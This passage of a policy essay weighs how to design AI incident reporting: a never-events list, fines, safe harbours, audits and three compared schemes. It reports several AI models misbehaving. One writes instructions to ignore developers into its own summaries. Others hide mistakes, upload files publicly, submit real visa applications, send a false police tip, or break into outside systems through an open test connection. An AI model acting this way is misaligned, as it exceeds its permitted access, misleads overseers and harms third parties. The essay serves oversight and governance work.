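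A never-events list would also take some decisions away from the companies. Under a process that OpenAI announced in September 2026, any employee can flag suspected misbehaviour by a model, and safety and alignment teams then decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI aims to publish the simplest cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, while complex cases take longer. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior leaders. Chen told Fried and Sabin that OpenAI was doing this voluntarily because the industry had no common disclosure standards. The process is an improvement, but OpenAI's own staff decide what counts at every stage.

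However, a list might draw effort away from everything it leaves out. OpenAI disclosed six incidents along with the new process. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions to ignore developers' messages into its own summaries. In others, models hid mistakes or uploaded files to public websites. None of these clearly matches the draft entries.

Two cases that Anthropic disclosed in October don't either. In one, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice government form found the real one on a State Department website when the practice version failed to load, and other runs did the same. Together, these runs submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. In the other, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic argues that secure infrastructure is only one layer of defence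 and that Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail.

A yes-or-no list also can't show that things are gradually getting worse. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, instead uses warning levels from 0, for normal operation, to 5, for a fundamental breakdown of control. Some dangers also lie outside the labs. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) were more concerned by a University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

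The best reply is to combine a list with wider reporting. Gailmard and colleagues recommend compulsory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for lesser harms. Their proposal only partly supports a never-events list, because an open connection that caused no harm would not be severe enough to require a report.

A large company's safety staff could investigate a few listed events a year and still have time for other work. The greater risk is that executives concentrate on whichever number the public sees. If a lab published only its count of never events, it could reduce that count while its models' behaviour got worse.

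A list confined to safety tests could also discourage testing, because a developer that ran no hacking evaluations would have no unsafe ones to report. Any scheme would therefore need a separate requirement to run the tests.

### The developer holds the evidence

The evidence that Claude broke into outside systems was in Anthropic's own transcripts, and the victims it reached in July had noticed nothing. A list can work only if somebody searches records like these and reports what they find.

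In 2026 both steps were largely voluntary. *The Courtesy Regime* points out that incidents came to light only because a victim, an outside researcher, a tester or the developer chose to speak. When reporting is optional, a lab's silence reveals nothing about its safety. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

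The essay also argues that companies have more reason to publicise failures that make their models look impressive, such as an escape through unknown software flaws, than less flattering ones, such as an escape through a connection somebody left open. This is only a tendency, since Anthropic did publish the less flattering kind, but it is a reason to make reports of mundane lapses compulsory.

A lab that searches diligently for past incidents can look as if it is doing worse. Anthropic's count rose from three incidents to four because it went back through its records and found one that was older than the other three.

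A rate would be just as misleading as a count. Anthropic's July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about 4 in 100,000. The wider search brought the total to seven in roughly 481 million transcripts, or about 1.5 in 100 million. The rate fell almost 3,000-fold because Anthropic added many transcripts from other kinds of work. With a fine of $1 million per incident, the wider search would have cost Anthropic another $1 million, while a developer that never searched would have paid nothing.

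Counting causes, as the draft entries do, would reduce this problem. If a single misconfiguration caused all four incidents, the count would have stayed at one and only the number of affected runs would have risen. Developers should also publish how many runs they searched and how, so that readers can tell whether a developer that reports no events has looked for them.

Companies have legal reasons to say little. Hoefer notes that a plaintiff or prosecutor can learn from a candid report what the company knew and when. Participants at The Future Society's meeting said that punishment discourages disclosure, purely compulsory schemes can produce reports written only to comply, and voluntary schemes miss serious harm.

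Several groups have proposed protection for companies that come forward. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends trials of legal safe harbours for early, candid reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also suggests a kind of bond, which developers would pay in advance and gradually get back if they took part in good faith.

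A safe harbour should not leave victims worse off. It could protect a developer that reports promptly from a regulator's fine, while still letting the organisation its AI attacked claim compensation. Some developers would still prefer to keep quiet to avoid those claims, so the scheme would need audits to make concealment risky.

Audits should be more practical at AI labs than in hospitals, where clinicians have to read patients' records. Software can search millions of transcripts, though Anthropic's first AI-led search missed an incident. An outside auditor could use a different model and add invented violations to the transcripts to measure how many the search finds.

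### Blameless postmortems and inexcusable failures

In a blameless postmortem, investigators ask what made a mistake possible instead of who should be punished for it. Anthropic invoked this practice in July when it took responsibility for the fixes. Calling a failure "inexcusable" would undermine this practice by ruling out any explanation in advance.

A list can presume an event was preventable without blaming an individual. Trajectory Labs reported that a gap in oversight opened when a manager went on medical leave. The manager was not at fault, but the firm should have had a way to supervise its agents when one person was away.

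England's experience suggests that people will struggle to remember this distinction if the label includes "never". The word could also lead people to confuse the list with AI "red lines". The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a session in which 76 experts discussed risks that nobody should ever permit. An unchecked internet connection is a much more ordinary failure, and "reportable containment failure" would be a better name for it.

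An investigation that avoids blame should still describe the decisions that led to the failure and the reasons for them, even if it names no one. In its July account, Anthropic attributes the open connection to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" but does not explain what each side misunderstood. Without that detail, other developers can't easily check whether they have made the same mistake.

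Developers also need to be able to correct their first account. Anthropic says its wish to disclose quickly limited its early analysis, part of which it has since withdrawn. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI, by contrast, waited a month after discovering the breach of Australia's Medicare portal to tell the government, and later apologised for finishing its internal investigation before sharing preliminary findings. A scheme that punished honest corrections would encourage similar delays.

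Even a good internal investigation does not settle what a developer owes outsiders. Mogull compares the 2026 break-ins to industrial accidents, because Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI for the test and was "downwind". The Leapfrog Group expects hospitals to apologise and waive costs after a never event. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to tell the affected organisation promptly and pay for the repairs.

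### Three designs

The table compares three ways to organise a scheme. The details are suggestions, and no organisation appears to have proposed any of the three in exactly this form.

| | Short list with penalties | Short list with disclosure, a halt and an investigation | Broad reporting with no list |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who classifies events** | Regulator | Developer at first; an outside assessor confirms | Whoever files the report; a central body sorts them |
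| **Review of entries** | Yearly, with notice of changes | Every six months, and before tests of a much more capable model | No entries; yearly review of the general definition |
| **Published counts** | Events and fines for each developer | For each developer: causes, runs affected, runs searched and who found the event | Industry totals and recurring causes, without company names |
| **Consequence** | Fine for each event | Affected runs stop until an outsider verifies containment; fines for concealment | Shared lessons |
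| **Main risk** | Developers search less | Developers fear the halt | Companies do not take part, or send too many reports to be useful |

Fines for each event would give developers a direct reason to install barriers. They would work best if regulators could detect events on their own. But regulators can't currently see inside labs' test environments, so they would depend on each developer for the evidence needed to fine it.

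Broad reporting would capture the visa applications and other surprises that no short list would include. The SAFE draft takes this approach, and GovAI wants compulsory reporting to cover near misses. The weakness of voluntary schemes is that companies may not take part. After eight years, companies have not contributed to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, as the organisation behind it had hoped. Outsiders can compile their own records, but only of events that somebody has made public. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), for example, has 487 entries and distinguishes real harm from demonstrations of what could go wrong.

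Several sources partly support the design with a halt and an investigation. GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, followed by checks that developers have fixed the problem. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to verify and strengthen containment before they restart agents. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could then require all relevant developers, including those that had not reported anything, to improve their security.

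The open connection at Irregular shows how the designs differ. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. A fine for each event would have given Anthropic a reason not to search. Under SAFE, Anthropic would have had four business days to send a confidential report, and other developers could have kept testing in the meantime. The halt design would have required a report within 24 hours, by 25 July, and stopped every developer's tests in the affected environments until an outsider had checked those environments.

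The best arrangement would combine this design for a few listed events with broad reporting for everything else. The halt needs limits, because a company racing its competitors could lose far more from a two-week halt than from a $1 million fine. It should cover only environments that share the fault, and end once an outside assessor has confirmed the repair. A developer that concealed an event should face a wider halt. In either case, the developer should not release the model until it has completed the interrupted tests. Otherwise, it could use the halt to avoid them.
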